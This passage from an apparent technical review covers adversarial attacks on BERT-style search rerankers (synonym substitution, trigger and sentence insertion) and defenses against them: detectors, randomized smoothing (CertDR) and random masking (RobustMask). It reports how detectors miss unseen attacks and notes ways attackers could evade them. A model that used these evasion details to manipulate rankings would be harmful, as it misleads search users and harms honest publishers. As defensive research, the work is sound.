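PPL(d) = exp( −(1/M) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives each token after reading those before it. If every token had a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. Odd word choices have low probabilities and push it up.

The acceptability filter uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and was trained on a public collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. It scores well-formed text near 1 and flags documents that score below a threshold.

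None of these three filters is trained on altered documents. Chen and colleagues used the training set only to choose the threshold with the highest accuracy. The remaining detectors are BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the pairs, with originals labeled 0 and altered versions labeled 1. One version of each classifier takes only the document as input, and another also takes the query.

### Accuracy on single documents

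Half the passages in the test set are altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy for detectors tuned or trained on all three attacks together. The last column gives the share of original passages that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | All | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 59.2% | 28.5% |
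| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% | 61.4% | 26.5% |
| Acceptability | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% | 73.1% | 26.2% |
| BERT | 93.1% | 97.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| BERT with query | 94.7% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 1.3% |
| RoBERTa | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| RoBERTa with query | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 0.5% |

Spamicity filtering fails on PRADA, while perplexity filtering fails on IDEM. IDEM's sentences tend to repeat query words, which the spamicity filter detects. PRADA's synonyms don't add this repetition, and the filter flags slightly fewer PRADA passages than originals. Perplexity works best on PRADA because swapping words one at a time produces unlikely phrases. In the IDEM paper, passages from ranks 51 to 100 had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 37.3 before any attack, 94.4 after PRADA, 50.9 after PAT and 36.4 after IDEM.

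Even against PRADA, the perplexity filter misses about a quarter of the altered passages and flags a similar share of originals. Unaltered web passages differ so widely in perplexity that many score higher than a fluent passage with a few odd synonyms. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues found the same overlap between unaltered passages and PAT's triggers. A threshold strict enough to catch the attacks therefore flags too many unaltered texts.

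In a test of the spamicity filter, the detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. On a sample of 50 passages, the filter caught 4% of those altered by PAT at a threshold of 0.30, 42% at 0.15 and 86% at 0.10. Low thresholds also cause many false alarms. On the benchmark, a threshold of 0.14 already flags 39% of the originals.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The classifiers lose their high accuracy on attacks they weren't trained on. The next table shows the share of altered passages that RoBERTa caught after training on a single attack, when it saw the passage without the query. The last row shows results for the acceptability filter with its threshold tuned only on PRADA.

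| Detector | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on PRADA | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on IDEM | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% |
| Acceptability tuned on PRADA | 83.2% | 82.1% | 38.8% |

RoBERTa's overall accuracy on an unseen attack is close to 50% because it classifies almost every document as genuine. An operator who monitored only the number of alarms would not notice the missed attacks.

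The acceptability filter performs much better. Its accuracy is 81.1% on PRADA, 80.5% on PAT and 58.1% on IDEM. It does well on PRADA and PAT because both break rules of grammar that the filter learned from unrelated text. The drawback of this generality is that the filter also flags more than a fifth of the original documents.

BERT generalizes a little better than RoBERTa to attacks it wasn't trained on, especially when its input includes the query. After training on IDEM, BERT detected 46.1% of PAT's passages with the query and 26.6% without it. Both attacks insert text related to the query, so a classifier that compares the passage with the query can detect what they have in common.

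### Are the near-perfect scores an artifact?

In the IDEM paper, Chen and colleagues asked computer science graduate students to judge whether passages had been altered, using 32 passages of each kind and two students per passage. The students called 55% of PRADA's passages altered, but also 31% of the untouched ones. RoBERTa, after training on PRADA, caught 99.8% of the altered passages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the untouched ones. Such high accuracy is suspicious for a task that people find hard, and the model may be relying on features that have little to do with manipulation and that human readers overlook.

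The paper's printed examples contain such marks. Its three PRADA versions of the baby carrier passage, made with different surrogates, all contain the stray "ord", and two begin with a lower-case "wear" where the original had "Carry". PAT's triggers all begin in lower case and run into the passage without punctuation. A classifier could separate these texts from their originals by checking for a capital letter at the start or for a fragment that doesn't belong. RoBERTa is case-sensitive and the most widely used version of BERT is not, which might explain part of RoBERTa's lead on PRADA.

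RoBERTa's failure on unseen attacks supports the same conclusion. PRADA and PAT share grammatical faults that the acceptability filter can detect, yet training on PRADA barely helped RoBERTa detect PAT. RoBERTa seems to have learned an easier cue specific to PRADA's output.

This evidence is suggestive but thin, since the examples all come from one passage. Chen and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on text with the capitals and spelling cleaned up, which would show how much these irregularities matter. They can't be the only signal, because RoBERTa also caught 96.1% of IDEM's sentences, which have normal capitals and punctuation. It may have learned to recognize BART's style in those sentences. If the irregularities do account for much of the success on PRADA, an attacker could remove them with a spell checker.

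Newer attacks leave fewer faults for a general filter to detect. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) uses a large language model to rewrite the document in steps, and on MS MARCO it found heavy overlap between the perplexities of the altered documents and their originals. The sentence-insertion attack of Bigdeli and colleagues hardly affects grammar. In 5,000 passages from ranks 51 to 100, their best insertions brought 62.2% of the passages into the top ten while raising average perplexity from 37.3 to 42.4 and lowering average acceptability only from 0.78 to 0.77. The acceptability filter was the benchmark's most reliable detector for unseen attacks, but such a small drop would give it little evidence of alteration.

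*Attack-in-the-Chain* suggests trying tools that recognize text written by language models and leaves this to future work. Such tools would also flag legitimate pages written with a language model's help.

### Filtering whole candidate lists

A search engine has to filter lists in which nearly all documents are unaltered. For their second test, Chen and colleagues took the top 1,000 BM25 candidates for each test query and replaced the original passages with their altered versions where these existed. Each list then had at most three altered documents, one per attack. They did not run BM25 again, so the lists may include altered passages that would no longer rank in the top 1,000.

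The altered passages reduced MRR@10 from 0.3919 to 0.3599. The table shows the results of filtering the attacked lists with each detector. The first MRR@10 column and the three columns after it use the thresholds from the single-document test. The last column uses thresholds adjusted for whole lists, where the classifiers flag a document only at a score of 0.99 or higher, instead of 0.5.

| Detector | MRR@10 | Altered documents removed | Honest documents removed per 1,000 | Relevant documents lost per query | MRR@10, adjusted threshold |
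|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 0.1215 | 46.9% | 303 | 0.74 | 0.3593 |
| Perplexity | 0.2734 | 49.3% | 262 | 0.31 | 0.3599 |
| Acceptability | 0.3040 | 72.4% | 264 | 0.26 | 0.3599 |
| BERT | 0.3793 | 94.2% | 43 | 0.05 | 0.3856 |
| BERT with query | 0.2803 | 95.7% | 20 | 0.29 | 0.3345 |
| RoBERTa | 0.3836 | 97.7% | 16 | 0.02 | 0.3852 |
| RoBERTa with query | 0.3447 | 99.2% | 8 | 0.13 | 0.3561 |

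The attacks lower MRR@10 by 0.032. Perplexity filtering lowers it by another 0.087, nearly three times as much. The acceptability filter also makes the results worse, despite its merits on single documents.

With their thresholds adjusted for the best rankings, these three filters catch almost none of the altered documents. The best perplexity threshold for whole lists is 472 instead of 44, and at 472 the filter catches 1.2% of the altered documents. The other two filters also catch very few at their best thresholds. In this test, no setting of a general-purpose filter gave noticeably better rankings than leaving the altered documents in place.

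BERT and RoBERTa are the only detectors that help, and only when they are not given the query. With the stricter threshold, each recovers about 80% of the loss caused by the attacks. Both were trained on all three attacks, so this result is for attacks the defender already knows. A classifier not trained on PAT or IDEM would leave nearly all of the passages altered by those attacks in the list and still remove some unaltered ones.

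### Why reading the query backfires

RoBERTa removes more altered documents, and half as many unaltered ones, when its input includes the query. This makes it a better classifier by ordinary measures, but filtering with it makes the attacked rankings worse because of which unaltered documents it removes.

Most queries have one relevant document, so the average number of relevant documents lost per query is roughly the share of relevant documents removed. Without the query as input, RoBERTa removes 1.6% of all honest documents and about 2% of the relevant ones, so relevant documents face little extra risk. With the query, it removes only 0.8% of honest documents but about 13% of the relevant ones, which makes a relevant document about 16 times as likely to be removed as the average honest document.

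Chen and colleagues explain that the detector starts to behave like a relevance model. An attack adds words that make a passage look relevant to the query, so in the training pairs, a close match with the query is a good sign that someone has altered the text. A close match also distinguishes truly relevant documents.

The benchmark's sampling probably makes this worse. All the original passages come from below rank 50, where relevant documents are rare, so the classifier sees very few unaltered passages that match their query well. The single-document test also has few such passages, so the same behavior that raises the classifier's score there ruins its results on whole lists. Adding relevant documents to the training set as unaltered examples might correct this. Chen and colleagues instead recommend leaving the query out.

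Similarly, the spamicity filter removes about 30% of all unaltered documents but roughly 74% of the relevant ones, because a page that answers a query tends to repeat the query's words.

### How a small error rate removes many honest documents

Even a good classifier removes far more unaltered documents than altered ones, because altered ones are so rare. Suppose a list of 1,000 candidates contains three altered documents. RoBERTa without the query as input catches 97.7% of altered documents, or 2.9 of the three on average. It also flags 1.6% of the 997 unaltered ones, so about 16 of the 19 documents it removes are unaltered.

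In general, if a share π of the documents is altered, and the detector flags a share t of the altered documents and a share f of the honest ones, the share of flagged documents that are really altered is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When half of all documents are altered (π = 0.5), as in the single-document test, 98% of the documents RoBERTa flags are altered. When only 0.3% are altered (π = 0.003), that share falls to 16%. For the perplexity filter on whole lists, it is about 0.6%, since the filter removes around 261 unaltered documents for every 1.5 altered ones.

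MRR@10 misses much of this loss. Deleting an honest document ranked below the relevant one does not affect the score, and deleting one ranked above it raises the score. The perplexity filter removes an average of 2.4 honest documents ranked above the relevant one. Many of these may be good answers that nobody has labeled, yet their removal counts as an improvement. This is one reason MRR@10 falls by only 24% when the filter removes about 31% of the relevant documents. The score also does not measure the harm to honest publishers whose pages are removed from the results.

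### The cost when nobody attacks

The benchmark doesn't test detectors on lists without an attack, so it doesn't directly measure their effect on clean effectiveness, but its figures allow an estimate. With the stricter threshold, RoBERTa, run without the query, removed 96.8% of altered documents, so the filtered lists were nearly the same as they would have been without an attack. The three originals started below rank 50 and would not have affected the top ten. Clean MRR@10 should therefore be around 0.386 with the filter, compared with 0.3919 without it.

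The loss of 0.006 is small but applies to every query, while the filter gains about 0.025 on attacked lists. Its average effect on MRR@10 is therefore positive only if attackers target at least a fifth of all queries, each with three altered documents. Operators may still find the filter worthwhile when attacks are rarer, because MRR@10 doesn't measure the benefit of keeping an advertisement out of second place.

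The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. Chen and colleagues chose theirs using lists that each contained altered documents. If attacks were rarer, the same classifier would need a stricter threshold and would catch fewer altered documents.

### Demotion instead of deletion

A detector could lower a suspicious document's score instead of removing the document, so that a false alarm would only move an honest page down the ranking. Most published tests of this idea address a related problem, in which an attacker plants passages in a collection so that a language model will retrieve them and give a wrong answer.

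*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) defends dense retrievers against planted passages. It scores each passage 20 times, each time hiding random tokens or switching off random parts of the network, and compares the gradients of the score with respect to a small set of the model's parameters. A planted passage often owes its score to a few carefully chosen tokens, so its gradients vary more from run to run. The method subtracts a penalty that grows with this variation and is strongest for passages with high scores.

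The penalty greatly reduced how often the system gave the attackers' wrong answers. Without an attack, however, it lowered answer quality from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, and from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO. It raised quality from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The experiments used only 100 queries per collection, so the smaller differences may be noise. The method took an average of 4.7 seconds per query, with only 50 clean passages and the planted ones to score.

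In the same comparison, *GRADA* (2025), which reorders passages by their similarity to the other retrieved passages, scored 0.251 on HotpotQA without an attack. The experiments on both methods used planted passages, not synonym substitution, so it is unknown whether demotion would lose fewer relevant documents than deletion does on Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

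## Certifying the top results by averaging over synonym substitutions

CertDR, from Wu and colleagues' 2022 paper on certified robustness, scores a document by averaging the scores of many copies in which words are randomly replaced with synonyms. An attacker's substitutions can raise this average only by a limited amount, which a developer can calculate. If the averages at ranks K and K + 1 differ by more than that amount, no permitted substitution can move a lower-ranked document into the top K. On whole web pages, CertDR certified first place for 15.5% of queries and the top ten for 3.0%. It also lowered clean MRR@10 by 18%.

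### What a certificate covers

A reranker has certified top-K robustness on the list for a query q if

rank of d′ > K for every document d below rank K and every d′ in B(d, ε).

CertDR's proof also covers an attacker who alters all the documents below rank K at once. It shows that each altered document stays below the document at rank K, whose text does not change.

With K = 10, a document on a certified list may still climb from rank 90 to rank 11, or from rank 8 to first place. Wu and colleagues leave certifying the order within the top K to future work.

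They set ε = 1, so the attacker may replace every word, far more than PRADA replaces. A 58-word passage with four synonyms per word has 5⁵⁸ possible versions, or about 3 × 10⁴⁰, and a certificate must cover all the versions of every document below rank K. Methods that analyze a network exactly, without trying each input, do not help either. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that nobody had scaled such methods beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values, far smaller than BERT.

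### From noisy images to swapped words

Randomized smoothing avoids the search by changing the model. A developer runs the original model on many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the outputs. The combined output changes slowly as the input changes, and a simple formula gives an upper bound on how fast.

The technique began with images. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defense, Li and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues then found the strongest one possible for Gaussian noise. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each noisy copy and takes a vote. Suppose the winning class receives a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B. No alteration of length less than

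R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then change the winner. The length is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99% to 1%, R is about 0.58. An alteration of length 0.5 could change a single pixel by half its range or many pixels by a little.

The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the alteration. Most noisy copies of the altered image could therefore also have come from the original, so the two votes cannot differ much.

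Stronger noise extends the guarantee but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. Cohen and colleagues also had to train the original model on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include any.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the guarantee from a classifier's top label to its k most likely labels. For alterations with an L2 norm below 0.5, they certified a top-5 accuracy of 62.8% on ImageNet, compared with the 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified for the top label alone. Search differs in that separate documents compete for rank, rather than labels for a single altered image, and the attacker alters documents outside the top K.

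*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted smoothing to word substitution by using random synonyms as the noise. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an undefended BERT classifier got 91% of clean reviews right, but only 20.1% under one synonym attack. The smoothed BERT classifier had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, so no attack with the permitted synonyms could push its accuracy below that. Smoothing works with BERT because it needs only the model's outputs. Earlier certified methods for text traced the range of possible values through the network layer by layer and needed one vector per word, so they did not work with BERT, which splits words into pieces.

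CertDR adapts *SAFER* to ranking. It averages relevance scores instead of counting votes, and it compares documents instead of classes.

### How far swaps can move an average

Besides the synonym set S_w, from which the attacker chooses, each word w has a perturbation set T_w, from which the defender draws random replacements. To make a random copy R of a document, the defender replaces each word with one drawn from its perturbation set, independently and with equal probabilities. The smoothed ranker's score is the average over all such copies:

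f̄(q, d) = E[ f(q, R) ].

Suppose the perturbation set of "buy" is {buy, purchase, acquire, get} and that of "purchase" is {purchase, buy, acquire, obtain}. An attacker who changes "buy" to "purchase" changes the defender's draws very little, because three of the four possible words stay the same. The overlap here is 0.75. For each word, the theorem uses the smallest overlap that any permitted synonym would leave:

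o_w = min over w′ in S_w of |T_w ∩ T_w′| / |T_w|.

Now compare the random copies of the original document d with those of an altered version d′. A copy of d′ could also have come from d if, at every changed position, the drawn word belongs to both perturbation sets. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is at least the product of the overlaps o_w. If all the perturbation sets of synonyms have the same size, each shared copy is equally likely under both documents and contributes equally to both averages. Only the remaining copies can make the averages differ, and their share is at most

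o_d = 1 − ∏ o_w,

where the product runs over all the words of the document. (If the attacker may change only a share ε of the words, the product runs over the words with the smallest overlaps, up to that number.) Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is that all the copies unique to d score 0 and all those unique to d′ score 1. The average then rises by o_d, which gives the ceiling

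max over d′ of f̄(q, d′) ≤ min( f̄(q, d) + o_d, 1 ).

Wu and colleagues reach the same ceiling by a longer route, optimizing over every possible scoring function with values from 0 to 1.

If a text has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the product of the overlaps is 0.84 and o_d is about 0.16. If the smoothed score is 0.30, no permitted swaps can raise it above 0.46. With twenty replaceable words at an overlap of 0.95 each, the product falls to 0.36 and o_d rises to about 0.64, so the upper bound for the same score is 0.94. For a 58-word passage in which every word is replaceable, the overlaps would have to average almost 0.99 to keep o_d at 0.5.

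Overlaps that high are possible because of how Ye and colleagues build the perturbation sets. They link words whose vectors are close enough to count as synonyms, so "buy" may connect to "obtain" through "acquire". If a group of linked words has fewer than 100 members, the whole group becomes each member's perturbation set. The sets are then identical, the overlap is 1, and swapping these words does not affect the average. The sets can differ only in larger groups, where each word's set consists of the 100 members with the most similar vectors. Synonyms also get sets of equal size, as the theorem requires.

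The limit of 100 words is a compromise. The table shows how the size limit affected film review classification with a small convolutional network.

| Largest perturbation set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% | 22.9 points |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% | 11.2 points |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% | 6.9 points |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% | 4.9 points |
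| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% | 2.4 points |

Larger sets overlap more, so certified accuracy comes closer to clean accuracy. But they also contain words further from the original meaning, and beyond 100 words the damage to the text outweighs the benefit.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the ceiling is tight. For any reranker and document, they construct another reranker that has the same smoothed score on that document and reaches the ceiling under the worst alteration. Nobody can therefore prove a lower ceiling from the smoothed score and the overlaps alone. The constructed reranker is artificial, because it gives a perfect score to every copy that only the altered document can produce. A real BERT reranker is unlikely to behave this way, so its smoothed score under the worst alteration is probably well below the ceiling. Proving this would require information about how the reranker scores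 other texts.

### The test for a ranked list

Let d_K be the document at rank K in the smoothed ranker's list. The list is certified if the ceiling of every lower document stays below f̄(q, d_K). Wu and colleagues simplify this by combining the highest score below rank K, which belongs to d_{K+1}, with the largest o_d of any lower document. The test is

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_{K+1}) − max o_d > 0.

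*SAFER* subtracts its bound twice because a change to a review may both lower the vote for the right class and raise the vote for the wrong one. In ranking, the attacker cannot change the text of d_K, so CertDR subtracts the bound only once.

The simplified test can reject lists that are provably safe. Suppose K = 10 and d₁₀ has a smoothed score of 0.55. The document at rank 11 scores 0.30 and has an o_d of 0.10. A long document at rank 80 scores 0.02 and has an o_d of 0.35, the largest on the list. The test gives 0.55 − 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.10, so the list is not certified. But the two documents' ceilings are 0.40 and 0.37, both well below 0.55. If the other documents have similarly low ceilings, the top ten are safe. Checking each document's ceiling separately would certify such lists with few extra model runs, because the smoothed ranker already estimates every document's average to produce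 the list.

A failed test therefore does not mean that an attack exists. Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative, meaning that they either prove that no harmful alteration exists or give no certificate.

### Estimating the averages

A document has far too many random copies for anyone to compute the exact average, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 copies. They follow the statistical procedure of *SAFER*, which relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. For a difference between two averages and a confidence of 95%, the possible error is

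2 · √( (ln 20 + ln 2) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of copies. With n = 1,000 this gives 0.086, the value in the CertDR paper. A list receives a certificate only if its score gap exceeds max o_d by at least this much. When max o_d is 0.16, as in the three-word example, the gap must be about 0.25. When it is 0.64, the gap must be about 0.73. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

The formula covers only the two documents at the cutoff, but those two are also chosen using estimated scores, so a document further down might have a higher true score than d_{K+1}. Covering the document at rank 10 and all 90 below it with the same inequality would raise the error to about 0.12, so a stricter procedure would certify somewhat fewer lists.

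Smoothing takes much more computation than ordinary reranking. With 1,000 copies of each of 100 candidates, one query needs 100,000 runs of the reranker instead of 100. A search engine could rank results using fewer copies and save the larger samples for certificates. Cohen and colleagues did this for images, where a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and a certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Even with 100 copies per candidate, reranking would still take 100 times as many runs.

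Preparing the model takes comparatively little time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a time overhead of two hours for CertDR and 15 hours for PIAT in *Stop Hardening Everything*, a study of a defense that edits a reranker's neurons. These figures presumably exclude the extra computation for each query.

### How many lists CertDR certifies

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 200 queries from each MS MARCO set, with 100 candidates per query. The table shows the certified robust query rate (CRQ), the share of queries for which the test establishes top-K robustness.

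| K | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, documents | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

BERT does best for most small values of K, but it certifies the top ten documents for only six of the 200 queries and the top ten passages for 19. The older neural ranker Duet certifies the top document for 9.5% of queries and the top passage for 7.0%, but it doesn't certify the top ten for any query in either task.

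These rates are far below the 87.35% that *SAFER* achieved on film reviews. Wu and colleagues suggest that relevance to a query is harder to model than the class of a single text, and that a requirement on a whole list is stricter than one on a single prediction. The test's arithmetic supports the second explanation. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps between neighboring documents add up to at most 1. Each certified cutoff needs a gap of more than 0.086 even if no word can be replaced, so at most eleven of the 99 possible cutoffs can pass for any one query. If the most replaceable document below the cutoffs has an o_d of 0.5, at most one cutoff can pass. Certifying a film review requires only one clear margin between two classes, and most reviews are plainly positive or negative.

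Large gaps probably occur mainly where the few relevant documents end and the irrelevant ones begin. This would explain why the rates fall as K grows, and why the passage rate can be 7.5% at K = 4 and twice that at K = 5. Wu and colleagues found that an attacker could easily lift the fifth passage into the top four, but could rarely lift lower passages into the top five.

BM25 keeps a rate of 0.5% on documents from K = 30 to K = 90, while BERT's rate is zero. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that BM25's word statistics resist attack better than neural word vectors. However, 0.5% of 200 queries is one query, which is too little evidence to compare the two models.

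A developer might raise the rates by using a steeper sigmoid function to turn the reranker's output into a score. This would push most scores toward 0 or 1 and could widen the gap at the cutoff without raising o_d, because the ceiling holds for any scores between 0 and 1. The smoothed ranking would then work more like *SAFER*'s vote and might lose some finer distinctions between documents.

### Why attacks still succeed on certified lists

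Wu and colleagues introduced the conditional success rate to compare CertDR with defenses that offer no proof. They attacked documents with PRADA and counted how many rose in rank, including only lists that had a certificate before the attack.

| Defense | Measured on | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all lists | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Training on random synonyms | all lists | 57.0% | 64.6% |
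| CertDR | certified lists | 40.0% | 57.4% |

A success rate of 40.0% on certified lists is consistent with the theorem, because it counts any rise in rank as a success, while the certificate only rules out entry into the top K (10 for documents and 5 for passages in this comparison). The share of attacked documents that entered the top K would test the certificate directly, and it should be close to zero.

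The 40.0% also comes from only six queries, because the certified rate on documents is 3.0% at K = 10. If Wu and colleagues attacked nine documents per list, as they did when they introduced PRADA, the 40.0% is based on 54 documents and has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points. The passage figure is more reliable because it comes from 30 lists, the 15.0% that have a certificate at K = 5.

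The choice of lists also favors CertDR in the comparison. A list passes the test only if every document below the cutoff has a small o_d, so attackers have few useful synonyms. PRADA would probably succeed less often on these lists against any reranker. A fair comparison would measure all the defenses on the same lists.

In the PIAT study, Liu and colleagues obtained a similar conditional success rate of 56.9% for BERT on passages. Under attack, MRR@10 fell from 0.3202 to 0.3026 with CertDR, a much smaller drop than without a defense. But the undefended reranker still scored higher after the attack, at 0.3225, because CertDR lowered the clean score by more than the PRADA attack lowered the undefended one. The same was true of the other two neural rankers in the study, and of all the rerankers and attacks in *Stop Hardening Everything*. A search engine operator who cared only about MRR@10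 would have done better without CertDR even if attackers had targeted every query. The method is worth considering only for an operator who values keeping promoted pages out of the top results, which MRR@10 largely doesn't measure.

### The cost in clean effectiveness

A BERT reranker with standard training ranks poorly when its scores come from random copies, because the copies contain odd combinations of words that were absent from its training data. On documents, smoothing alone cut the reranker's MRR@10 from 0.4428 to 0.2259. Wu and colleagues therefore train the reranker with a hinge loss on a random copy of each training document. This raised MRR@10 to 0.3635, still 18% below the original.

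The PIAT study (2023), *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Stop Hardening Everything* (2026) later measured again how much performance drops on clean data. The table lists their results by year, all for models trained with noise.

| Year | Reranker | Test set | MRR@10, undefended | MRR@10, CertDR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BERT | MS MARCO documents | 0.4428 | 0.3635 | 18% |
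| 2023 | BERT | MS MARCO passages | 0.3831 | 0.3202 | 16% |
| 2023 | PROP | MS MARCO passages | 0.3902 | 0.3351 | 14% |
| 2023 | Conv-KNRM | MS MARCO passages | 0.2461 | 0.1816 | 26% |
| 2025 | BERT, trained on pairs | MS MARCO passages | 0.343 | 0.319 | 7% |
| 2025 | BERT, trained on pairs | TREC DL 2019 | 0.857 | 0.774 | 10% |
| 2026 | monoBERT | MS MARCO passages | 0.383 | 0.321 | 16% |
| 2026 | monoT5 | MS MARCO passages | 0.394 | 0.332 | 16% |
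| 2026 | monoBERT | TREC DL 2019 | 0.825 | 0.684 | 17% |
| 2026 | monoT5 | TREC DL 2019 | 0.851 | 0.709 | 17% |

*Stop Hardening Everything* also includes experiments in which the defenders prepared for attacks written by a language model. In these, CertDR's clean score was slightly lower, at 0.310 for monoBERT on passages. This difference is puzzling, since neither CertDR's noise nor its theorem depends on a particular attack.

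The 2023 and 2026 results are not independent of each other or of the original paper. The studies share several authors, and the two BERT results on passages are nearly identical before and after smoothing. *RobustMask* comes from a different group, and its loss is less than half as large.

Differences in noise training may explain much of this. Without it, smoothing lowered the score by similar amounts, 49% in the original paper and 43% in *RobustMask*. In *RobustMask*, MRR@10 fell to 0.195, barely above BM25's 0.187, so smoothing alone removed nearly all of BERT's advantage. Noise training recovered 63% of the lost score in the original paper and 84% in *RobustMask*. The second group may have trained for longer or on more examples. *Stop Hardening Everything* reports that CertDR's training data had only 20,000 examples.

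Other differences could also contribute. The *RobustMask* reranker, which learns to judge which of two passages is more relevant, started from a lower score and so had less to lose. The original test used long documents, which random swaps may harm more. The size of the perturbation sets also matters, as the film review results show. Smaller sets would reduce the loss of clean effectiveness but certify fewer lists. *RobustMask* gives no certified rate for its own version of CertDR and cites the original 9.5% for the top ten passages, so it is unclear whether the version with the 7% loss would provide the same protection.

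The loss of 0.0629 in the 2023 test with BERT is equivalent to the right answer dropping from first to second place for one query in eight. It is slightly larger than the 0.0606 that the undefended reranker lost under the PRADA attack, and it affects every query, whether or not anyone attacks.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker may use. If the attacker picks a word outside the synonym set, its perturbation set may not overlap with that of the original word, and the ceiling no longer holds. *RobustMask* calls this assumption unrealistic and proposes hiding random words, which needs no synonym list. A defender using CertDR can include more synonyms to be safe, but o_w is the smallest overlap over the synonym set, so each addition can only lower it and make certificates rarer. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues built the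 perturbation sets from the same synonym sets as the attack, which is the most favorable case for the defense.

The perturbation sets of a word and its synonyms must also be the same size. The grouping method in *SAFER* ensures this, but a simpler design may not. If "buy" had a set of four words and "purchase" a set of two, a shared copy would be twice as likely under the altered document, so it could contribute different amounts to the two averages.

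The proof does not cover insertions or deletions, including the one-word insertion that Karmakar and colleagues tested. *Stop Hardening Everything* tested CertDR on monoBERT against two attacks that do more than substitute synonyms. A gradient-based attack that changes text at several levels, from words upward, had a success rate of 59.2%, and an attack that adds sentences written by a language model had a success rate of 68.8%.

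CertDR also assumes that the query and the top K documents are unaltered. The certificate applies to documents already on the candidate list, so it does not cover a page that enters the list only after its author has swapped in some of the query's words. It also does not help with a page whose author altered it before the search engine first indexed it. Such a page may already be in the top K when the engine computes the certificate, which would then show only that lower-ranked pages cannot enter the top K.

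The theorem in *SAFER* could also address this last problem, because it limits how far the average can fall as well as how far it can rise. Undoing an attacker's swaps could therefore lower a page's smoothed score by at most its o_d. If a page in the top K has a smoothed score more than o_d above that of the document at rank K + 1, it would have ranked above that document even without the swaps.

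## Certifying the top results by random masking

RobustMask (Liu et al., 2025) scores a document by averaging over many copies, each with a different random selection of words hidden. An attacker's words are visible in only some copies, so those words can raise the average by only a limited amount. This limit holds for any words the attacker chooses, so RobustMask, unlike CertDR, doesn't need a list of synonyms. In a small test with BERT, hiding 60% of the words cut PRADA's success rate from 78.6% to 33.3%. But the theorem behind RobustMask's certificates contains an error that makes almost any ranking look provably safe, so the published certificates are not reliable.

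### From hidden pixels to hidden words

Levine and Feizi (2019) developed the method for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, to guarantee robustness against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Their classifier keeps k randomly chosen pixels, blanks out the rest and labels what remains. It does this 10,000 times and chooses the most common label. If the attacker has changed only a few pixels, most of the masked copies show none of them and are identical to copies of the original image masked in the same way. The attack can change only the labels of the other copies.

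On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, keeping 45 pixels gave an accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. For more than half of the images, no change to 8 or fewer pixels could alter the answer. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but halved the guarantee to 4 pixels. An actual attack on the classifier that kept 45 pixels had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, so the guarantee understates how well the classifier resisted that attack.

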